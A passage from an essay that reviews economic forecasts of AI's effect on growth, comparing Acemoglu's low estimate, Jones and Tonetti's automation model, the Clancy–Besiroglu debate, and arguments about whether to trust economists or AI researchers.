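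About half of the fourteen estimates that Cunningham collected use some version of this method. The IMF's forecast for Europe reuses Acemoglu's exposure, profitability and savings figures almost unchanged, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, also uses the 23 percent figure. The low forecasts are therefore not fully independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were.

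Haskel and Corrado, who call the method "task accounting", offer a more independent check. They treat AI as an innovation and project its effect from trends in investment in software, research and data. According to a talk summary from MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, their central estimate is that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the US and 0.3 points in Europe. That is well above Acemoglu's figure but far below explosive growth.

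### What the calculation leaves out

The exposure ratings and the experiments date from the first wave of chatbots. The office workers used ChatGPT-3.5, and the programmers' tool ran on a descendant of GPT-3. The ratings allow for software that developers might build on such models, but Acemoglu did not use a broader measure of what that software might eventually do. His formula can include new capabilities only if someone measures exposure and savings again.

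Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out new products and new kinds of work. He accepts that these could add more than doing existing tasks more cheaply, but doubts that AI companies are aiming for them. He leaves out AI that speeds up research because he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within ten years. Aghion and Bunel omit it too, and say their estimate may therefore be too low. This omission matters most for the dispute because much of the case for explosive growth depends on faster research.

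Other omissions would lower the estimate. Adopting a new technology costs money and disrupts firms, and in 2019 fewer than 1.5 percent of US businesses had invested in AI. Some new products, such as manipulative advertising, may also do harm while adding to GDP. Acemoglu concludes that 0.66 percent is probably an upper bound. That is reasonable for the AI of 2023 doing existing tasks, but not for the AI that businesses will be using in 2034.

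Acemoglu's model contains a version of explosive growth. If machines are productive enough, the feedback between output and machines makes total output infinite. He adds a condition that rules this out. The condition is harmless in a ten-year forecast where AI affects under 5 percent of tasks, but it means the paper does not test the claim that full automation would make growth explode.

### Revisions since 2024

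Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate. In June 2026, he still expected AI to raise total factor productivity by about 0.55 percent over a decade, with 5 percent of tasks profitably automated (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). In April, he said that widespread automation would not arrive in the next few years (Hemmadi 2026, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*).

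He told Lichtenberg that for huge productivity gains, "we really, really need something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially all human tasks). He doubts that such AI is near, because current models perform badly in much real-world work and miss connections between fields. So his low forecast depends heavily on a judgement about technology that can't be made from economics alone.

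The OECD's economists have raised their estimates. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth?*, expected AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. A review by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, put the range for the US at about 0.3 to 0.7. By December 2025 the first paper had a new version, and its abstract, as quoted in a Japanese blog post (himaginary, 2025, *奇跡か伝説か?*), gives a range of 0.3 to 0.9. The top of that paper's range rose by half in about a year but is still below one point.

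### A century and a half of 2 percent growth

US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870. In a 2026 article discussed on the blog Conversable Economist, Charles Jones lists some of the inventions of that period: the combustion engine, aeroplanes, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet. Several changed almost every industry, and many also made research easier, but none appears to have changed the long-run growth rate.

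Jones's most striking example is computing. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, a doubling about every two years. Growth of 2 percent a year over fifty years makes people only 2.7 times as rich. A forecast of economic growth based on computing power alone would have been far too high.

Growth may even have fallen below 2 percent without all of these inventions and a growing research workforce. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, quotes Jones's warning that population may not keep growing. If the population shrinks, AI could do an enormous amount of research and only keep growth from slowing.

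Those who expect explosive growth reply that no earlier machine could replace labour in general. Each took over some tasks, and people moved to the others. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones also treat AI as the latest step in 200 years of automation, but they ask whether constant growth should continue. The reply is a good answer to anyone who uses the growth record to rule out explosive growth after full automation, because the record contains no case of full automation. The record also doesn't go back as far as the acceleration in growth around the Industrial Revolution. But the reply does not support forecasts that partial automation will make growth explode, since computers have already automated a vast amount of work without doing so.

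The steady average also hides temporary surges. Aghion and Bunel compare growth in labour productivity before, during and after two of them.

| Technology | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–1932) | 1.4% (1933–1938) |
| Digital technology, US | 1.4% (1984–1995) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–2017) |

If AI follows one of these patterns, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth for about a decade, and then the effect will fade. Some of the European surge may have been recovery from the First World War, although Aghion and Bunel leave out 1914 to 1920 to limit this problem. The comparison makes one extra point of annual growth a reasonable forecast for a technology as important as electricity.

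### How long new technologies take to spread

Electricity entered American industry in the 1890s, overtook steam around 1920 and finished replacing it in the 1940s, according to Rinehart. Farmers in the Wheat Belt began using tractors in the 1920s, but those in the Corn Belt took another twenty years to adopt them widely. Automatic telephone exchanges took almost a century to replace hand-operated ones.

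Aghion and Bunel explain why electricity took so long to raise productivity. Early factories drove all their machines from one rotating shaft, and owners who switched to electric power at first kept the shaft. Productivity rose only from the 1910s, when small motors let each machine run by itself and owners could rearrange the factory floor into an assembly line. Computing had a similar delay. The first microprocessors appeared in the early 1970s, about 25 years before the American productivity surge. Acemoglu cites an estimate that digital technologies take at least twenty years to raise productivity noticeably.

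Long delays would lower annual growth even if AI's eventual effect is huge. A tenfold rise in output adds about 26 percent a year if it takes ten years, but less than 5 percent a year if it takes fifty.

However, we can use a lag to predict when the gains will arrive only if we know when it began. A thirty-year lag from ChatGPT's release would end in 2052. Aghion and Bunel count from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, and conclude that the gains should arrive within a few years. Users also need less new equipment for AI than they did for electricity, and ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release. But the example of the factories shows that having a technology is different from reorganising work around it. AI might avoid much of that reorganisation if it could do a worker's entire job, but probably not if it does only parts of jobs. The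 diffusion argument is therefore a strong reason to expect little added growth over the next decade, but a much weaker one over the century.

The economists Moll and Imas (2026) make this argument in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, even though they believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun. They consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, and point out that growth of 4.7 percent would double incomes in 15 years. They have also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

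Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five things at once:

- automation that spreads quickly through the whole economy
- continued high spending on whatever AI automates
- buyers for the extra output and firms willing to invest
- no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy a lot of value
- explosive technological progress from automated research

If each of the five conditions had a 70 percent chance of holding and they were independent, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. But they are related, since rapid automation, for example, would encourage investment. The last condition is also not strictly necessary, because in Trammell and Korinek's models automated production can raise growth dramatically while people still do the research. The list still makes a good case against double-digit growth by the mid-2030s.

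### Baumol's cost disease

Even rapid progress in part of the economy can add less to overall growth over time. William Baumol, an American economist, described the mechanism in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces many times more. Orchestras still have to raise musicians' pay, or the musicians will find other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and a growing share of spending goes to the work that has improved least.

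Suppose spending is split equally between two sectors, and productivity rises by 10 percent a year in one and not at all in the other. Overall growth starts at 5 percent. If the elasticity of substitution between the sectors' products is one half, the improving sector's share of spending falls to 28 percent after twenty years, and growth falls to 2.8 percent. After fifty years growth is below 1 percent. Output never quite reaches four times its original level, even if productivity in the improving sector keeps rising by 10 percent a year.

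The OECD's forecast subtracts this effect from the gains within each sector. Acemoglu's does not, because Hulten's theorem holds the shares fixed. With so few tasks affected, though, the shares would hardly change.

Advocates of explosive growth answer that full automation would leave no sector to fall behind. They are right if machines can do all the work and buyers accept the results. If people still do a large part of the work, cost disease limits how much richer the economy can become, but growth could still be very fast for a time before the economy reaches that limit. In the example, if productivity in the improving sector doubled every year, output would rise almost fourfold in ten years, an average of about 14 percent a year.

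## The case for a slow acceleration held back by bottlenecks

Cost disease limits growth only while people still do part of the work. The economist Charles Jones expects machines to keep taking over the remaining work and growth to speed up as they do, but over decades. In slides for a May 2026 talk, he wrote, "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will lift growth above its 150-year average of 2 percent a year. If machines end up doing nearly everything, he thinks the rate could pass 5 percent. He wrote the paper before he joined Anthropic as a paid employee in June 2026, on leave from Stanford.

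### The weak-link formula

The bottleneck argument draws on the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made a rubber seal brittle. The rest of the shuttle, however good, could not make up for the seal. According to Conversable Economist, the accident helped inspire Michael Kremer's 1993 model of economic development, in which one badly done task can ruin a whole product.

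Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same idea to automation. Take a group of tasks on which the economy spends a share s of GDP. Let X be the amount of those tasks that gets done, Z the amount of all other tasks, and Y total output, each set to 1 today. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, the standard formula is

1/Y = s/X + (1−s)/Z

If machines make the first group of tasks free and unlimited, X becomes infinite and s/X drops to zero. If nothing else changes, Z is still 1, so

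Y = 1/(1−s)

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. Free, unlimited software would therefore raise output to 1/0.98, a gain of 2 percent. Making half of GDP free would double output, and making 90 percent free would raise it tenfold. For any elasticity σ below one, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), which gives these results:

| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
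|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all paid labour (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of GDP | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% of GDP | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They treat the second row as a rough picture of AI that does all cognitive work, and the gain in that row is less than a fifth of GDP.

That figure is too low as a forecast because it assumes displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48 percent instead of 19. The difference grows as more tasks are automated. With 90 percent of tasks automated and an elasticity of one half, the table shows a tenfold gain. Erdil and Besiroglu get a hundredfold gain in the same case because ten times as many people now work on the last tenth of tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's full model,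 workers do move in this way.

The best evidence for a low elasticity comes from spending on computers. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its enormous growth since the 1970s should have raised computers' share of income. In US private business, that share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity between capital and labour. They regard these as an upper limit for σ, since firms can also respond to costs by automating more tasks. This evidence doesn't show how fast machines will take over new tasks, which the model treats separately.

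### What past automation contributed

To estimate that speed, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks in US private business machines had done since 1950. Official statistics don't include this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each sector, the tool listed a hundred or more essential tasks that people could in principle do, and estimated how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By its estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950, 55 percent in 1975 and 81 percent in 2023. That means they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

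In the model, replacing a worker with a machine doesn't immediately raise productivity, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. After adjusting for rising education, they find that people hardly improved at all. To illustrate, they ask how much better a graduate today would be than a graduate in 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer.

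They then work out what would have happened if firms had kept buying better machines after 1950 but used them only for the tasks that machines already did. At least 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared, because cost disease would have shifted nearly all spending to the tasks still done by hand. Freezing automation in 1987 instead would have eliminated half of TFP growth in retail and software and a fifth in the computer industry.

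The 87 percent is less solid than it looks. With an elasticity of 0.1 it falls to 57 percent, and with 0.5 it rises to 134 percent, meaning that TFP would have shrunk. Halving ChatGPT's automation rate has a much larger effect. The machines' advantage drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the loss in that case. In their January 2026 draft, they called the ChatGPT estimate the key "weak link" in their results. The March draft still gives no margins of error for it, and its ChatGPT instructions for the motor industry refer to "the fraction of farms" that have automated each task, evidently left over from agriculture. The general finding, that growth came from using machines for more and more things, is plausible without the exact percentage.

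### Two simulations

The second half of the paper runs the process forward. It adds the feedback between output and research, so that better machines keep taking over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate this loop twice. In one run, machines improve as they have in private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. The March draft gives these results:

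| | Past pattern continues | Whole economy behaves like computing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth per person at the start (2020) | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth per person in 2040 | 2.2% | 9.6% |
| Income in 2040, compared with steady 2% growth | 3% higher | 2.4 times as high |
| Later | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 | Infinite income around 2060 |

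For anyone alive today, the first run looks almost the same as business as usual. In the second, growth passes 20 percent some time in the 2040s or 2050s and then explodes. That run starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, so rather than dating the explosion to 2060, it is safer to say that it comes about forty years after machines everywhere begin to improve as computers have.

Jones and Tonetti also vary how automation ends. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about half a percent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. In the slower run, these futures look the same for the next 75 years, so we could not use growth data from this century to tell which one we were in.

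The estimates have changed with each revision, the latest of which Jones and Tonetti released in November 2026. In the slow run, income in 2060 was 19 percent above trend in the January draft, 13 percent in March and 15 percent in Jones's slides from May. The fast run has changed more. Between March and May, its growth rate for 2040 rose from 9.6 to 13 percent, and its income in 2050 rose from about seven times the trend to more than twenty. The slow result has therefore been fairly stable, while the fast one is sensitive to small changes, as one would expect of a self-reinforcing process.

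### Elasticity against speed

Jones and Tonetti offer a rough test of whether growth will eventually explode. It compares the strength of the feedback with the current growth rate:

feedback ratio = (h + x/(1−σ)) / g

Here h is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity, which they set at 0.5 percent by judgement, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth rate of total output, about 3 percent. Growth explodes if the ratio is above one, unless some tasks stay human for ever, and settles at a steady rate if the ratio is below one.

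Putting different values into this formula shows what the result depends on. The left column uses half of ChatGPT's estimate of past automation, the middle column uses the full estimate, and the right column uses the rate in the computer industry.

| Elasticity | x = 0.85% | x = 1.7% | x = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 1.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
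| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.30 | 2.83 |

Growth explodes at the speed of the computer industry whatever the elasticity, and never does at half the measured speed. The elasticity determines whether growth explodes only in the middle column, where the main estimate is almost exactly at the threshold for explosive growth. A more precise calculation in the paper gives 0.95, just below the threshold, which implies that growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year. That rate assumes that population grows by 1 percent a year forever, and half that population growth would halve it.

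Being slightly above or below the threshold makes little practical difference for a long time. With an elasticity of 0.5 and automation at its past pace, growth eventually explodes, but this takes about 170 years according to another of the paper's approximations. Much faster automation could bring explosive growth this century, but a higher elasticity alone would not.

As long as labour's share of income holds steady, growth per person in the model is roughly h + x/(1−σ). For growth to reach 20 percent a year with an elasticity (σ) of 0.3, machines would have to take over nearly 14 percent of the remaining human tasks every year (x). The stock of human tasks would then halve every five years, instead of every forty as it has since 1950. If labour's share fell, which seems likely at that pace, automation would have to be even faster.

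### Objections from people who expect faster growth

Coey accepts the paper as a measure of past automation but doubts that it will change any AI optimist's mind. One of his objections is that firms will direct research at the bottlenecks because that is where the profits are. The paper's model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at all tasks in fixed proportions, so nobody in it can concentrate on the hardest ones. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, gives Coey some theoretical support. In its model, machines improve as they gather data, and capital flows towards the tasks with the least data when tasks are hard to substitute for one another.

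Firms have always had this incentive, however, and their past efforts are already part of the measured 1.7 percent. The objection works only if AI makes research on bottlenecks more effective than it used to be. Coey thinks it may, by helping scientists find and recombine earlier work and choose better experiments. That would change the parameters that Jones and Tonetti fit to past data.

He also points out a real gap in the model, which doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI that improves AI cannot advance faster than the rest of the economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model AI improving AI and find that an explosion is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) presents this result alongside Jones and Tonetti's. Coey's proposal to add "digital workers" as a third input would change the model less, because the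 model already treats a digital worker that can do a human task as a machine that has become good at it. But the model does rule out a machine becoming good at a great many hard tasks at once.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, more than double the figure in Jones's fastest run. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep some jobs for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten. McCluskey thinks AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs the economy needs for growth. He argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to carry what they learned from one task to another, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 could hardly show it. He thinks general-purpose robots now mainly need ordinary hardware engineering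 and more training.

McCluskey and Jones disagree much more about robots than about growth theory. McCluskey himself expects that putting his assumptions into Jones's model would produce his forecast. He goes too far when he says that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. He expects energy to be one of the remaining limits, and if the energy supply grows slowly, the elasticity determines how much that holds back everything else. Jones's slides give a reason to doubt the 2030 date. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after they completed a US government desert race in 2005.

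### Where Clancy and Besiroglu agree

In their 2023 debate, the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu argued over these same points and ended up closer together than their odds suggest. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent if AI can do the vast majority of human tasks, while Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent, mostly at the low end of explosive. Besiroglu also saw about an 80 percent chance that AI would match people across the board this century, which fits the roughly even odds he and Erdil gave for such AI arriving and explosive growth following.

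Clancy began with a simple account of why a century of automation left growth unchanged. Suppose that inventing anything requires many different tasks, and that each task takes 1 percent more work every year because ideas get harder to find. If machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, the people they replace can retrain and help with the rest. The extra workers offset the extra difficulty, and growth stays at 2 percent. On this account, the two ways to make growth explode are to automate much faster and to automate everything.

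Besiroglu replied that even with a quarter of tasks left to people, automation could raise output tenfold or a hundredfold. The weak-link formula supports the tenfold figure at best. If displaced workers move to the remaining quarter, output rises sixteenfold at an elasticity of one half and about sevenfold at 0.3. Still, a sixteenfold rise over twenty years means growth of 15 percent a year. Besiroglu added that stubborn bottlenecks would delay an explosion but not prevent it, because automating the last tasks would release all the productivity those tasks had held back.

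Clancy had the stronger argument about directing research at the bottlenecks. Rising wages have increased the reward for replacing workers for a century, and countries now spend far more on research, yet growth has not picked up. That suggested to him that Besiroglu's model was missing something.

Besiroglu then conceded that explosive growth "most likely requires accelerating or full automation", which is Clancy's condition. But he disputed that AI would automate tasks at the old pace. He argued that engineers had to invent every earlier machine and each took over only a few tasks, whereas AI could take over many at once, and more computing power could replace some of the inventing. He expected computing power to grow from enough to automate the first 20 percent of tasks to enough for 90 percent within a few decades at most.

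If the share of tasks done by machines rises from 20 to 90 percent in thirty years, machines take over about 7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti's approximation then implies that growth per person would be roughly 10 percent a year at an elasticity of 0.3. If the rise took twenty years, growth would be about 15 percent, and it would just reach 20 percent at an elasticity of one half. If it took a century, which Besiroglu said Clancy's argument needed, growth would be about 3.5 percent.

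## Arguments for trusting economists, AI researchers or neither

Unlike Clancy and Besiroglu, most readers of their debate can't check the models behind it, so they have to decide whom to believe on other grounds. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) thought that a layperson can sometimes have good reasons for trusting one of two rival experts over the other. He named five kinds of evidence to look for: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with them, their credentials, signs of bias and their past accuracy.

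### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Laypeople can check some of an expert's arguments themselves. Anyone can see the problem with a ten-year forecast that assumes AI will get no cheaper, as Acemoglu's does. But few people outside economics can judge whether the elasticity of substitution between tasks is nearer 0.3 or 0.7. In such cases, Goldman suggests watching how the experts argue. If one expert keeps rebutting the other's points and the other never answers, the first probably knows more. This test doesn't settle the growth debate, since Clancy and Besiroglu each had good replies to the other.

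A head count favours slow growth, since twelve of Cunningham's fourteen estimates are low. Goldman uses probability theory to show when such a count is misleading. Suppose that economists are twice as likely to forecast slow growth when it is coming as when it isn't. Someone who starts at even odds and hears one such forecast should move to odds of 2 to 1, or 67 percent. If a second economist agrees, the odds change again, by a factor of

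P(second agrees with first, if first is right) / P(second agrees with first, if first is wrong)

If the second economist worked independently, this ratio is also 2, and the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If the second would have followed the first either way, the ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence, even if a hundred others follow in the same way.

The low forecasts are only partly independent of each other, because many of them share Acemoglu's method or his inputs. The high forecasts aren't fully independent either, since Erdil worked on both GATE and *Explosive growth from AI automation*.

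Credentials don't favor one camp over the other either. Acemoglu has a Nobel Prize, as do Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, but none of them won it for forecasting AI's economic effects.

Goldman thinks past accuracy may be the best evidence, because a layperson can often check a prediction once its date arrives. Only an astronomer can say today whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Laypeople will be able to check some growth forecasts fairly soon. Moll and Imas's bet runs through 2033, and McCluskey's forecast is for 2040. Until then, laypeople can judge the two fields only by their records on related questions, such as how fast AI would improve or economies would grow.

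That leaves bias. AI researchers often have money at stake, and economists have professional habits that could distort their judgement in the other direction.

### A question that belongs to two fields

Goldman's layperson chooses between two experts on the same subject, but economists and AI researchers know different subjects. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) examines experts who pass judgement outside their own field. His opening example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it didn't work.

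Pauling strayed into a field that other people already knew well. Ballantyne is more interested in what he calls hybridized questions, which require evidence or skills from two or more fields. Researchers need palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, for example, to explain why the dinosaurs died out. AI's effect on growth is also a hybridized question, and both camps trespass when they answer it. Acemoglu trespasses when he judges that artificial general intelligence is not near, as do Erdil and Besiroglu when they judge how much an economy could save.

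Ballantyne considers three excuses for trespassing and finds that they seldom work:

- The other field has nothing relevant to offer. Neither camp can claim this, since growth depends both on what machines can do and on what stays scarce.
- Evidence from one's own field settles the matter. But 150 years of 2 percent growth cannot settle what would follow full automation, and a model that assumes full automation cannot show that it will happen.
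- Skills carry over from one field to the other. This is tempting here because both fields use a lot of mathematics, but psychologists have found that skills carry over poorly between unlike settings.

People can also use a skill where it doesn't apply. In one study, researchers included an unanswerable question among ordinary maths problems: if a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, how old is the captain? About three quarters of the pupils gave a number.

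One remedy Ballantyne allows is to make a claim conditional. An economist who says that growth would reach 20 percent if machines could do every task is making a claim about economics alone. Conditional forecasts let experts stay within their own fields, but only if the condition is precise. In Trammell and Korinek's formula, growth depends on how much a machine produces relative to its cost, so "AI that can do every task" is too vague a condition, and an economist needs engineers to say what such machines would cost.

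Ballantyne suspects that we must trespass into other fields to answer most of the important questions, and he advises doing it together with people from those fields. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers allow, provided the trespasser knows whom to defer to and how. Moll and Imas come close to this when they accept the technologists' view of AI's abilities and dispute only what it implies for growth. Jones went further by joining Anthropic, where he can learn about AI from the people who build it. But the job also makes him less independent, because it gives him a financial tie to an AI company.

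### The case for economists

Growth is an economic outcome. GDP counts what people pay for, so a forecaster has to work out what buyers will want, what will stay scarce and where displaced workers will go. Even economists can neglect these questions. Diane Coyle complains in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) that nearly all economic studies of AI concentrate on productivity and few cover what the extra productivity will be for. A forecaster who looks only at AI's abilities leaves out even more of the economics.

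In a Stanford podcast interview introduced by McDowell (2026), Jones recalls being at the 2016 conference where Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones argues that this is because a radiologist's job consists of perhaps ten or twenty tasks. If AI reads the easy scans, radiologists can spend more time on the hard ones, and their work becomes more valuable. Hinton understood image recognition as well as anyone, but his prediction also depended on how hospitals use radiologists. One famous mistake shows that AI experts can go wrong in this way, but not how often they do.

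Economists also know how past technologies spread. Jones points out that US income returned to its 2 percent growth trend about a decade after even the Great Depression. Because the trend has continued through both major inventions and a severe slump, it is a sensible starting point for a forecast.

Moll and Imas hold this position without doubting AI itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes "economic skeptics" who disagree among themselves about when such AI will arrive but expect it to transform the economy only in the 2040s or later.

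The argument for trusting economists assumes that economies will absorb AI much as they absorbed electricity and computers. Economists know most about how that happened, but judging whether AI is similar enough for the comparison to hold partly requires knowledge of AI. Trusting economists also doesn't yield a single growth forecast, since economists such as Acemoglu and Korinek disagree.

The main objection to trusting economists is that they are cautious by profession. According to Alma Mater, Besiroglu told his Stanford audience that they prefer simple models grounded in observable data and consider abilities that AI doesn't yet have too speculative to include. They study the effects of existing technologies getting cheaper more than the effects of new kinds of technology. Besiroglu is on the other side of the debate, but others have noticed the same caution. Coey, for example, remarks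 that a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised every building block in Jones and Tonetti's model.

This caution protects economists from hype, but if they all leave out effects that nobody can measure yet, they will all underestimate a technology whose main effects are still to come. Goldman thinks a field-wide bias is harder for outsiders to detect than a financial one, because the colleagues who vouch for an expert share it.

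In a talk recorded in the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025), Jones said that he had spent his career on the graph of 2 percent growth, so he would expect to lean towards the pessimists. He nevertheless expected AI to change things profoundly over the next 25 years. His view deserves more weight than the same view from someone who had always held it.

### The case for AI researchers

Past growth is a poor guide if the cause of future growth is new, and AI researchers know AI best. Some of them also foresaw AI's progress. Jones told the podcast that Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have been describing the same sequence for ten years or more. In it, AI first automates software engineering, then improves its own algorithms, then does any job that a person can do on a computer, and finally helps to design good robots. "It feels like we're on track," he said. At a lecture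 in Berkeley, he reportedly said more directly that technologists had been right about AI's development in recent years.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) attributes the forecasting success of AI researchers and futurists to their method. He argues that economists usually start from what AI can do now and extend the trend. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers would do well at tasks for which a programmer could specify the rules, but within a decade AI systems were learning tasks whose rules nobody could specify. Other economists described AI as a machine for making predictions shortly before it began to write and draw. AI researchers and futurists have more often asked how hard a task is in principle, for example by comparing computers with the brain. Ray Kurzweil used this approach in 1999 to predict human-level AI for 2029.

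Erdil accepts that extending trends often works better for tasks that AI can already do. But he expects most of the economic gains to come from tasks that AI can't do yet, where trends are little help.

Erdil's examples support the method more than the profession. Osborne is himself a machine-learning researcher. Erdil shows how badly people once judged AI's future by reproducing a 2016 table by Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, of what AI could and couldn't do. The table mentions neither programming nor mathematics. Hanson was extending AI experts' own estimates of their progress when he forecast in 2012 that human-level AI was a century or more away. Some AI researchers foresaw recent progress, but it is much easier to identify them now than it was then.

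Reasoning from the brain is also less exact than it sounds. Erdil's estimate depends almost entirely on the range he chose for the computing needed to discover algorithms as good as the brain's. He assumes that this amount lies somewhere between what developers have already used and 10^45 operations, and that it is equally likely to fall within any tenfold step of that range. If the total used grows a thousandfold by 2030, that covers three of at least fifteen steps, which gives a chance of up to 20 percent that developers will have found such algorithms by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says that the true figure should be well above 10 percent because developers could make up for worse algorithms with more computing power.

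Trusting AI researchers about growth also requires assuming that AI's abilities are the main unknown and that economic growth will follow from them. It also matters which researchers one asks, since the typical AI expert in Karger and colleagues' survey did not expect explosive growth.

Many of the researchers with high forecasts also stand to gain if others believe them. AI companies raise money by promising that AI will transform the economy. Amodei runs one, Douglas works for it, and Besiroglu runs Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. The reports reached unfavourable conclusions 38 percent of the time when non-profit organisations funded the research, and 5 percent of the time when drug companies did. Such differences can arise without anyone lying, because financial interests can also shape sincere opinions.

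Financial interest is a good reason to discount these forecasts, but not to dismiss them. If the industry's leaders have said the same thing for ten years, many of them probably joined the industry because they already believed it. That would make them an unrepresentative sample without making them dishonest. The companies also don't always publish the most exciting numbers. Coyle reports that Anthropic's own scenarios have growth of 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent a year, with only the one labelled "extreme" in double digits. Financial interest also affects some claims more than others. Anyone with the training can check the algebra in a growth model, whoever paid for it, but to accept a chief executive's hunch about 2035, they have to trust the chief executive's judgement.

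### The case for neither

A doctorate in economics or computer science doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting, which requires choosing a sensible starting estimate, attaching a probability to it and revising that probability as news arrives. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance. He adds that experts are prone to much the same biases as everyone else.

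In *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*, the technology investor Charles Ferguson (2026) criticizes today's technologists as too optimistic about AI's benefits and accuses mainstream economists of "tunnel vision". Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that their initial beliefs may be the cause. If so, neither group's confidence comes mainly from evidence the other lacks.

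Mizrahi's claim goes too far as a claim about experts in general. Astronomers predict eclipses, mechanics fix cars, and engineers landed a spacecraft on the Moon, which Goldman points out nobody could do by guessing. But Mizrahi's doubts have more force for long-range growth forecasts than in most fields, because forecasters may never find out whether they were right, while a mechanic finds out quickly.

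A more serious difficulty is that rejecting both camps doesn't produce a forecast. Someone who then assumes 2 percent growth shares most economists' starting point, while someone who looks back over ten thousand years and expects growth to speed up again shares Besiroglu's. Even a forecaster with an excellent record must choose a reference class, the set of past cases that supplies a starting estimate. Choosing between "earlier inventions" and "earlier accelerations" requires some view of both AI and economics.

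### Facts that would favour one position

Several of the premises behind these positions are open to evidence:

- Did the people who foresaw AI's recent progress also foresee its economic effects? If they were right about the technology and wrong about jobs, as Hinton was about radiologists, that is a reason to trust them on AI but not on growth.
- Do the two camps still disagree about growth when they assume the same AI? If they do, knowing more about AI will not settle the matter.
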